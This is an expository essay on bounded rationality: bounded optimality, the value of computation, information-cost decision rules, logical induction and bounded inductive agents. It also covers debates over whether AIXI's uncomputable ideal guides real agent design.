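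However, working out that level requires knowing what is in the urn, and the example assumes that the calculation takes no effort. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) notes that Simon's ideas helped describe how real people and organisations decide, but did not lead to a general theory of how a limited agent should decide.

### Deciding how long to think

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested counting thought as one of the costs of a decision. He called the usual maximising of expected utility type I rationality. Type II rationality means maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. A type II chess program with one minute per move would examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find in that minute.

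But the program would have to know which lines those are, and working that out also takes time. Suppose a driver could save ten minutes by studying a map for four minutes. The driver doesn't know this beforehand, and might spend a minute estimating whether the map is worth studying. But deciding whether to spend that minute also takes thought, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

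The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that this regress doesn't make optimal deliberation incoherent. Roughly, he put the possible actions, the ways of choosing among them, the ways of choosing among those ways, and so on into a single set of options. He proved that under certain conditions this set already includes every further level, so one choice from it can settle all the levels. This proves that a consistent solution exists, but a limited agent would still have to find it.

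John Conlisk took a more practical approach in his 1996 survey *Why Bounded Rationality?* A theorist can stop the regress at some level by assuming that people follow a simple rule there, such as copying their neighbours or repeating what worked last time. The choice of level is a matter of judgement.

Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by assuming that the agent never reasons about its own limits. It searches at random until its time runs out. An observer can describe the agent as trading results against effort, even though the agent never considers the trade-off.

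### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian changed what has to be optimal. Instead of looking for the best action, or the best thinking before each action, they ask which program a given machine should run. An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs program $l$ in those environments.

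Unlike in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment here doesn't wait for the agent's answer, so a slow program acts late and gets the utility of its late actions. The definition therefore needs no separate penalty for thinking. It also avoids a regress, because any time a program spends deciding how long to think is already part of its running time.

For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move. By Russell and Subramanian's figure, though, it might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules. That program is boundedly optimal, and by definition the computer can run it.

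Finding that program is far beyond anyone's ability, so Russell and Subramanian worked out a simpler case, a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the best network that has finished.

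Suppose one network takes 2 seconds and reads half the postcodes correctly, another takes 6 seconds and reads 90% correctly, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| 2-second network only | 40% |
| 6-second network only | 36% |
| 2-second network, then 6-second network | 48% |

With both networks, the next letter has a 60% chance of arriving when only the quick answer is ready and a 20% chance of arriving after both have finished, which gives $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.48$.

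Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. The sorter performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

A sequence of networks is useful only when the deadline is uncertain. If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount $c$, it should run the network with the highest accuracy minus $c$ times its running time. The slow network scores higher at $c = 0.05$ (0.6 to 0.4), and the fast one scores higher at $c = 0.15$ (0.2 to 0).

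### Who finds the best program?

Bounded optimality counts the time a program takes to run but not the effort of finding it. That effort is small for the mail sorter. There is always an optimal sequence that runs its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible selections from 40 networks. A computer can find the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps by building long sequences from the best shorter ones. No comparable shortcut is known for finding the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer.

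The designer usually runs the search once, while the agent benefits from it on every decision. A search that costs a million dollars and saves one cent per letter pays for itself after 100 million letters.

The designer can also learn the components from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned network is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within $\varepsilon_q$, then the resulting program falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$. If $\varepsilon$ is two percentage points and $\varepsilon_q$ is one, the shortfall is at most four points.

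Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe bounded optimality as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer. Designing a boundedly optimal agent is hard in general, and the designer also has limited time.

An agent may also design part of itself by doing work now to build a resource that will save work later. Sunehag, whose 2026 theory compares systems at each work budget, argues that the value of such a resource depends on how much it helps with later tasks and what it takes to obtain and maintain. He mentions a neural network trained on the values a chess engine's search gives to moves. The network plays strongly without searching during the game, because the engine did the searching beforehand.

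### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster processor may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Program $l$ has it if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and all sufficiently complex environments,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

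where $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times faster, $n$ measures how complex the environment is, and $V^*$ is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity.

Under this weaker standard, a designer can build a program without knowing when its deadlines will fall. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If there are three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the program runs the first procedure twice and the third once.

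If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, an optimal program for the original machine runs the first procedure and then the second. It reaches a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. On a machine four times faster, the all-purpose program reaches 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so its quality is always at least as high as the optimal program's on the original machine.

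A manufacturer can supply a machine that is four times faster. But the definition allows any constant $k$, so a program that needs a machine $2^{100}$ times faster would also qualify. Universal search looks optimal for the same reason. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property is of little use if $k$ is enormous.

### The value of a computation

An agent can also decide whether to keep thinking. Reasoning about one's own reasoning is called metareasoning. Around 1990, Russell and Eric Wefald developed a form of it that treats each computation as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. The benefit comes entirely from the chance that the computation will change what the agent does.

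For example, suppose a chess program is choosing between move A, which is worth 0.5, and move B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.1. B is worth 0.4 on average, so without further analysis the program should play A. If it analyses B first, half the time it will switch to B and gain 0.2, so the analysis is worth 0.1 on average. The program should do the analysis if the time it takes reduces the expected value of the game by 0.03, but should play A immediately if the reduction is 0.12.

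Suppose the program could instead find out whether A is really worth 0.45 or 0.55. It would know A's value more precisely, but A would still look better than B. The analysis therefore has no value for this decision, and the program shouldn't spend any computation on it.

Estimating the value of computations one at a time takes little computation, but it can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose each of two analyses is equally likely to move the estimate for B up or down by 0.08. One analysis alone can raise it only from 0.4 to 0.48, which is still below A, so it appears worthless. Two together have a one-in-four chance of raising it to 0.56, which makes the pair worth 0.015 on average. If each analysis lowers the agent's utility by 0.005, the agent will start only if it evaluates them together. Considering every combination of computations would bring back the regress, so practical systems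 use approximations. Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that these approximations are optimal.

The problem of when to stop also arises with language models. Sunehag describes controller programs that check a model's answer and either return it or request another attempt. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues trained three language models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward rises when reasoning makes the right answer more likely and falls as the reasoning gets longer. They reported that the models used 20% to 37% fewer tokens while performing about as well.

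### A price on departing from the default

Ortega and Braun measure the cost of a decision by how far it moves the agent from what it would have done without thinking. They start with three assumptions about the cost of changing from one state of information to another:

- The cost depends only on the probability of the change.
- The costs of successive changes add up.
- Less probable changes cost more.

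An agent can make a change of probability 1/4 in one step or in two steps of probability 1/2 each, and the total cost has to be the same either way. Only a logarithm turns multiplied probabilities into added costs, so a change of probability $p$ must cost $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$, where $1/\beta$ is the cost per unit of information.

Their physical argument is that every change of information requires a physical change, which takes at least the energy given by Landauer's limit. The actual amount depends on the device. Turning a train around and moving a molecule from one half of a box to the other can each set one bit, but turning the train takes far more energy.

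Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the agent would choose option $x$ by default, and $U(x)$ the utility of that option. The agent should pick the probabilities $p(x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent's choices depart from the default, and is zero if they don't depart at all.

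At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a small amount of probability from one option to another. The benefit of adding probability must therefore be the same for all options:

$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\Big) = \text{constant}$$

Solving this for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

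Suppose a commuter takes the car 60% of the time by habit, the bus 30% and the bicycle 10%, and these options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3. At a price of 1, the three weights are $0.6e \approx 1.63$, $0.3e^2 \approx 2.22$ and $0.1e^3 \approx 2.01$. Dividing each by their total of 5.86 gives the second column of percentages. The third gives the percentages at a price of 0.25, where $\beta = 4$.

| | Default | Price 1 | Price 0.25 |
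|---|---|---|---|
| Car (utility 1) | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Bus (utility 2) | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| Bicycle (utility 3) | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| Expected utility | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.94 |
| Cost of deciding | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

As the price falls towards zero, the commuter almost always cycles, which is the best choice under the usual theory. As it rises, the commuter goes back to habit. An option with a default probability of zero is never chosen, whatever the price. Developers often use an objective of the same form when they fine-tune language models, with the original model as the default, to increase the model's reward without moving it too far from its earlier behaviour.

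The rule puts a price on information, not computing time. If an agent has two options with equal default probabilities, choosing one with certainty costs $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when the price is 1. The cost is the same whether the question is "Is 7 a prime number?" or "Is Goldbach's conjecture true?", even though the second is unsolved. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work.

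If an agent draws $\alpha$ options at random and takes the best one, its choices are provably almost the same as the formula's with $\beta = \alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large. But when $\alpha$ is large, both methods nearly always choose the best option, so the theorem gives little information about an agent that makes only a few draws.

### Explaining people by their limits

Psychologists have used these ideas to explain why people make apparent mistakes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method, called resource-rational analysis, in 2020. A researcher specifies the problem people are trying to solve, the mental operations available to them, and the time and effort each one takes, then works out the best way to solve the problem with those operations. If people don't behave as predicted, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

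In 2014, Edward Vul, Griffiths and two colleagues published a model that illustrates the approach. Suppose a person has to guess which of two options is right. Given the evidence, the more probable option has between a 50% and 100% chance of being right, with every value in that range equally likely. Someone who could calculate perfectly would always pick that option and be right 75% of the time. In the model, people instead imagine possible outcomes, each drawn with the correct probabilities, and pick the option that comes up most often.

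| Outcomes imagined | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% |

If acting on a guess takes ten times as long as imagining one outcome, a person who imagines one outcome per decision gets about 13% more right answers per hour than a person who imagines three. Imagining three is better only if acting takes more than 39 times as long as imagining an outcome, and imagining five is better only if it takes more than 95 times as long. People who decide after imagining a single outcome may therefore be using their time well, even though they are wrong more often.

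Critics object that researchers can wait until they see the results before choosing how much time or effort the model assigns to thinking and acting. If people seem to imagine three outcomes, a researcher can infer that acting takes 60 times as long as imagining, and if they seem to imagine five, that it takes 100 times as long. A model that researchers can adjust to fit any result explains very little. The best defence is to measure these values separately, or to fit them in one experiment and use them to predict the results of another. For example, if researchers double the time that acting takes, the model predicts whether people should imagine more outcomes, and people may not behave as predicted.

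### Uncertainty about mathematics

The time and computation needed for thinking affect what an agent can reasonably believe, as well as which action it takes. Some facts follow from what the agent already knows but would take too long to work out.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If statement A implies statement B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, as $1 + 1 = 2$ does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as certain of the digit as of $1 + 1 = 2$, even if it has never calculated it. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of 0.

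A person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 10%. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and later called such time-limited estimates dynamic probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that these estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because making them obey would itself take computation.

### A market in mathematical statements

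Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect consistency with a weaker requirement. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a separate process publishes more proofs, and the prices change. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

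Traders can profit from mispriced shares in a statement without understanding the statement. If shares in a statement and in its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be guaranteed \$1. To prevent traders from doing this forever, the sum of the two prices has to approach \$1.

The same reasoning leads to a probability of 10% for the digits of π. Suppose the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" keeps falling below 9 cents for later and later digits. A trader buys these shares whenever that happens, but limits its new bets until the old ones are settled. If no fast method can predict the digits, about a tenth of the shares pay \$1, and the trader makes at least one cent per share on average. Its profits would grow without limit, so the prices can't keep falling that low.

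Many statements can be neither proved nor refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, traders would be betting on whether statements are provable, not whether they are true. It explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every world consistent, by the rules of simple logic, with what has been proved so far. Unprovable statements can therefore keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

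Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. It works in three steps each day.

1. It collects the trades of the first $n$ traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders, where $n$ is the number of the day.
2. It limits each trader to a budget and combines the trades, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trade can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

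Because $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ never exceeds 1, the combined trader can never make more than a dollar in total. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

Suitable prices always exist because trades have to change smoothly with the prices. This holds even for paradoxical statements such as "The price of this statement is below 50 cents," which is true and worth \$1 if its price is below 50 cents, and otherwise false and worthless. If a trader switched suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. But a trader that switches gradually must neither buy nor sell at some price, and that price is stable.

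### What the market guarantees, and how slowly

In the long run the prices become fully consistent probabilities. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches \$1, even if its proof won't appear until much later. Given unlimited time, a logical inductor also does at least as well as the universal prior at predicting sequences of observations, up to a constant factor.

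The algorithm is extremely slow. To find the day's prices, it tries possible sets of prices one by one and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements being traded. With 100 statements, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations for each set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on details they leave open, but they call it "abysmal".

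A useful trader may also take a very long time to join the market. If the list is ordered by program length, a trader that takes 40 bits to describe may be around number $2^{40}$. It would start trading after about a trillion days, with a weight of at most 1 in $2^{2^{40}}$, the same share that SIMPLE gives to a 40-bit program.

A better algorithm could avoid some of these delays, but no algorithm can give a computable limit on how long learning takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any confidence level, a day after which the price stays above that level. If a statement isn't a theorem, its price eventually stays below some level short of 100%, so it would be below that level at some point after the calculated day. A program could then determine whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking for this failure, which is impossible. *AI Research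 Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory doesn't include estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks.

A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to think about or what to do. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, as a theoretical model whose ideas might lead to practical methods.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

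Oesterheld and colleagues developed a related theory for decisions. Their agent faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates what it will receive. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
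- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The total reward on those tests must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

For example, suppose that on each turn the agent can take either a fixed sum or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. The fixed sum always pays what was promised, so the agent can't keep estimating less than that. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If no fast method can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49. The same reasoning applies to promises closer to 0.5.

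The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of the fixed sum and 0.5. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn that much too. It has to learn to bet when the fixed sum is 0.3 and take the sum when it is 0.6. Standard decision theory only prescribes calculating the digit, which may be impossible in practice.

The theory also covers decisions whose rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent only compares promised rewards with the rewards it has received. Option B gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take A almost every time.

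Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction on each turn. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

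The auction takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If the hypotheses take on the order of $g(t)$ steps on turn $t$, the agent takes on the order of $g(t) \cdot q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as desired. The agent generally can't be as fast as the hypotheses, just as a predictor that learns every fast sequence can't be fast.

Learning can still take an extremely long time. In one version, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(t \cdot i^2)$ on turn $t$. After 1,000 turns, the allowances total about 12, which limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.012. But suppose the first hypothesis bids 0.5 and always earns it back. The fifth hypothesis would need about 150,000 turns to save enough from its allowance alone to bid more, and the tenth would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$. Other allowances would give different numbers, but the theory guarantees good behaviour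 only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing for every possible problem.

They also studied two such agents playing a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Many learning methods end up defecting. Two boundedly rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its reward on the current turn, because they don't compare that reward with what defecting would have earned. But cooperation isn't guaranteed. The theorem allows the agents to settle close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own.

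## Does an ideal that nobody can run still tell us anything?

Bounded optimality and logical induction are standards that account for limited computing. Defenders of AIXI want to keep the unlimited ideal as well, much as physicists still study a perfect engine that nobody can build. Some critics reply that the ideal describes a different activity from the thinking real agents do.

### The perfect engine

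Genewein and colleagues tentatively compare AIXI with thermodynamics. They want an upper limit because extrapolating from today's systems could miss future systems that work very differently.

By the laws of thermodynamics, an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases waste heat at $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat it takes in into work, whatever its design. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, this limit is 50%. A real engine that manages 35% is at 70% of the limit, so its designers know they can gain at most another 15 percentage points at those temperatures.

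Nobody can calculate AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, so nobody can tell whether a language model is at 70% of the limit or at 7%. Unlike the limit on an engine's efficiency, the score also changes with the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective" for that reason.

The perfect engine also delivers no power, because it reaches its maximum efficiency only by running infinitely slowly. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn used a simple model to calculate the efficiency of an engine running at maximum power. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, it is about 29%. Bounded optimality is a similar standard for agents, defining what is best when slowness is a disadvantage.

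AIXI is more useful for showing what extra computing can't do than for showing what real systems can do. If no agent with unlimited computing power can solve a problem, no real agent can either. For example, no amount of computing could distinguish Heaven from Hell before the first press of the button. But if AIXI can solve a problem, it doesn't follow that any real system could.

Another objection is that an agent's average performance over all computable worlds is weak evidence of its usefulness in ours. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the worlds to those that interest people, but that a strict restriction would remove many of AIXI's guarantees. They prefer a softer approach, such as choosing a different universal machine or training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Either choice adds knowledge of our world to the theory, which makes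 the bound more relevant but less universal.

### Poe and Shannon on chess

*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells an essay that Edgar Allan Poe wrote in the 1830s about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was touring America. Poe argued that a machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply follows necessarily from the position. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the Turk, but his reason, that no machine could play chess, was mistaken.

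In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited power could play chess perfectly. It would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. He also described a practical version that looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, using faster hardware and many new ideas, such as skipping sequences that can't affect the choice of move.

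Yudkowsky argues that Poe, unlike Shannon, was confused about what playing chess involves. Someone who can write a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power understands the problem, even if a practical solution is decades away. Yudkowsky thinks Solomonoff did for learning from evidence what Shannon did for chess.

A reader of the dialogue objected that Shannon had achieved much more than Solomonoff. Shannon's method for perfect chess is finite, though by his estimate it involves about $10^{120}$ lines of play, roughly the number of operations that Lloyd allows for the whole universe. His practical method could run on a real computer. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead for each side takes about 810,000 positions, which is enough to beat some beginners. Solomonoff's method needs infinite computation, and even a computer the size of the universe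 could try only the programs shorter than about 400 bits. The dialogue includes the concession that Solomonoff induction is harder to approximate than perfect chess.

The same reader pointed out that several stages lie between having no idea how to do something and doing it. One might first know how to do it with infinite computing power, then with a computer as big as the universe, then with one a few thousand times too large, and finally with a real one. Each stage may take as much insight as the one before. Solomonoff completed the first stage, and Shannon came close to the last.

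The practical method need not resemble the unlimited one, either. Another reader gave the example of sorting a list. With unlimited computing, a program can try every possible order until it finds a sorted one, which for 20 items means up to $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. Merge sort, a standard method, takes at most 69 comparisons and never tries whole orders. A programmer who knew only the first method would still have made progress, because that method specifies what a sorted list is.

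These examples support the ideal as a definition but count against it as a method. But anyone can use 19 comparisons to check that a list of 20 items is sorted, while nobody can check whether a given action is the one AIXI would take.

### A search over every practical strategy

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that theories of this kind can't guide the design of real agents at all. The argument goes as follows.

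1. A theorist who wants to define ideal behaviour starts with a class of practical strategies. For Solomonoff induction these are the computable predictors, and for logical induction they are the traders that run in polynomial time.
2. Experience reveals which strategies do well. The theorist therefore defines rationality as searching the whole class and following the best strategy, or an average that favours the better ones.
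3. This rule does about as well as any strategy in the class, which is hardly surprising, since it can consult them all.
4. The rule itself is usually not in the class. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, and a logical inductor is slower than its traders.
5. Any agent that somebody builds is a single member of the class. If it helps to average over hypotheses or to prefer simple ones, some practical strategies already do so. The theory describes only what an agent could gain by doing these things impractically.

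nostalgebraist concludes that the theory doesn't say which strategy to build, and that calling a good strategy an "approximation" of the ideal explains nothing. A strong chess player often makes the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and trusted the most successful ones. But the player isn't doing that, even roughly.

One reader objected to the first two steps because Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses about the world by their probability rather than choosing strategies by their results. This makes little difference, because a hypothesis's weight after some data is its starting weight times the probability it assigned to those data, and that probability measures how well it predicted them. The objection is stronger for AIXI, which averages over environments and then plans, but planning for the best average result still amounts to a search over all policies.

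The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Averaging over a huge class can take little computation if the class has the right structure, as it does in the agent that Veness and his colleagues built. The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests. The gap in computing time between the rule and the class can therefore be small. It can't disappear when the class contains every strategy within a time limit, because no fast predictor can learn every sequence that fast programs generate.

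Most of the discussion concerned the last step. One reader pointed out that searching every line of play in chess is impossible, but searching a few moves deep works fairly well. nostalgebraist replied that the same ideal can have many shortened versions, some good and some useless. For example, the first ten terms of one formula for π, $4 - 4/3 + 4/5 - \dots$, give 3.04, while the first term of a formula by Srinivasa Ramanujan gives 3.1415927. Both formulas give π exactly with all their terms, so their exactness can't explain why Ramanujan's is so much better when cut short. The short search works in chess because people can roughly judge an unfinished game.

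A better reply is that designers can start from the ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. The reader's example was working out how a depth camera has moved by comparing two of its images. This is very hard in general, but becomes easy if one assumes that the whole scene has shifted, turned or stretched uniformly. If the system later fails, its designers can check that assumption first, for instance by looking for someone walking past. The Veness agent fits this description. It assumes that recent bits are enough to predict the next one, so its designers could expect it to fail on the digits of π.

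This reply only partly answers the claim that the theory gives no guidance. The ideal helps designers list what they have given up, but it doesn't tell them which assumptions suit the world, and working that out is most of the design work. Genewein and colleagues accept a similar point when they write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, and that progress comes from making the search more efficient.

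nostalgebraist's argument therefore does most damage to AIXI as a recipe. It leaves the upper bound alone, since a rule can beat every practical strategy without being one. It also leaves the definition alone if the definition's purpose is to say what success means. It does count against a definition that is supposed to explain how successful agents work.

### A table that never thinks

Richard Ngo develops that last point in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian probability defines an ideal of rationality, and that this ideal should shape how we think about less capable agents. Ngo compares the ideal with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a gigantic table of stored responses.

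Ngo's version of Blockhead stores the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive over a million years. It would behave like a superintelligence throughout without reasoning about anything. At one bit per second, the table would need more than $10^{1083}$ entries for the first hour alone. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is misleading in the same way. It simulates every possible universe, and studying that process may reveal little about thinking, even if both lead to the same answers in the limit. The comparison suits AIXI because Leike and Hutter used such a table to prove that computable policies can come close to AIXI's score.

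Ngo also doubts that the ideal gives people useful advice. In an invented conversation, Alice tries to think more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, describe each one as a complete universe, and calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible. Bob, the Bayesian, rejects each proposal as a waste of limited time. People can justify his remaining advice, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes, without the ideal.

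A reader answered with an example from work. A large company's spelling checker combined two quantities, each raised to a power that the developers had fitted to data. The reader recognised the formula as a distorted version of Bayes' rule and could see no reason for the two powers to differ. The test data overlapped with the training data, so the fitted values only seemed to help. Fixing the overlap improved the checker. Bayes' rule exposed a mistake that other people had missed, but the reader applied it to a small, well-defined problem and didn't need a prior over all programs.

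Another reply was that scientists often learn about finite things from infinite limits, for example when they treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. This works because they know how large the error is. In a container with $10^{22}$ molecules, the number on one side varies randomly by about one part in $10^{11}$. No one can calculate a comparable error for Solomonoff induction, since no program can determine how far a partial calculation is from the final value. The reply therefore shows that some ideals are useful without establishing that Solomonoff induction is one of them.

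### A different question

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in his sense has finite processing power, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. AIXI has insufficient knowledge but unlimited computing resources. On Wang's view, it therefore answers a different question, rather than the same question with a time limit left out.

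A person crossing a road has to decide what to pay attention to, which memories to consult and when to stop thinking. AIXI doesn't have to make these decisions, because it can compare its whole history with every program before each action.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, also rejects a universal intelligence detached from physical limits, and gives an example of what the ideal leaves out. Suppose an agent learns by noticing what follows each image it sees. Even a black-and-white camera with 10 × 10 pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different images. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any image twice among a billion would be about 4 in 10 trillion. So the agent has to treat many different images as the same, and choosing which differences to ignore is a large part of being intelligent. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because real images are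 far from equally likely and many learning methods don't rely on exact repeats, but every limited agent still has to ignore something.

Legg and Hutter replied to Wang that it would be odd to call a machine unintelligent just because it had no limits. Both sides have a point, because people use "intelligence" to mean both what a system can achieve and how well it copes with limited means. Wang's definition is the better guide for designing a real agent. But it doesn't refute AIXI as an upper bound, since no agent can exceed AIXI's average reward, however well it copes with its limits.

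### Missing from its own hypotheses

Another objection would remain even if AIXI could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains itself or another AIXI. Time limits don't remove the problem, because a time-limited agent such as AIXI*tl*, for instance, takes far more steps per turn than the programs it considers.

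The difficulty arises when two AIXI agents play a game against each other. Each agent's true environment includes the other agent, so that environment has a weight of zero. Bayesian updating multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero. The theorems that guarantee good predictions require the truth to start with some positive weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Each agent might still predict the other well for a while using some computable imitation of it, but nothing guarantees this.

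AIXI also treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Critics worry that it might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it, because none of its hypotheses includes the fact that this computer chooses its actions. Defenders reply that a computable world can still include a rule that rewards stop once the computer breaks. AIXI could learn this rule from minor damage, as children learn from pain. That would work only for dangers that give some warning before they become fatal.

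*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a similar blind spot that doesn't involve other agents. Suppose an alien offers us a device and claims it can always tell whether a program will halt, which no program can do. We would doubt the claim, but enough successful tests might convince us. Solomonoff induction gives the claim a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A richer formal language would allow more hypotheses, but Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently powerful language can define truth for its own statements. The same problem would therefore return if the alien claimed to have a device that recognises those truths.

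Such a device probably can't exist, so this hardly matters in practice. It matters more for the definition, because if an ordinary person can reasonably consider a possibility that the ideal reasoner must rule out, the ideal isn't perfect even by its own standard.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues redefine a hypothesis as a whole universe that generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore predicts what it will do, and learns about itself from its behaviour the same way it learns about everything else.

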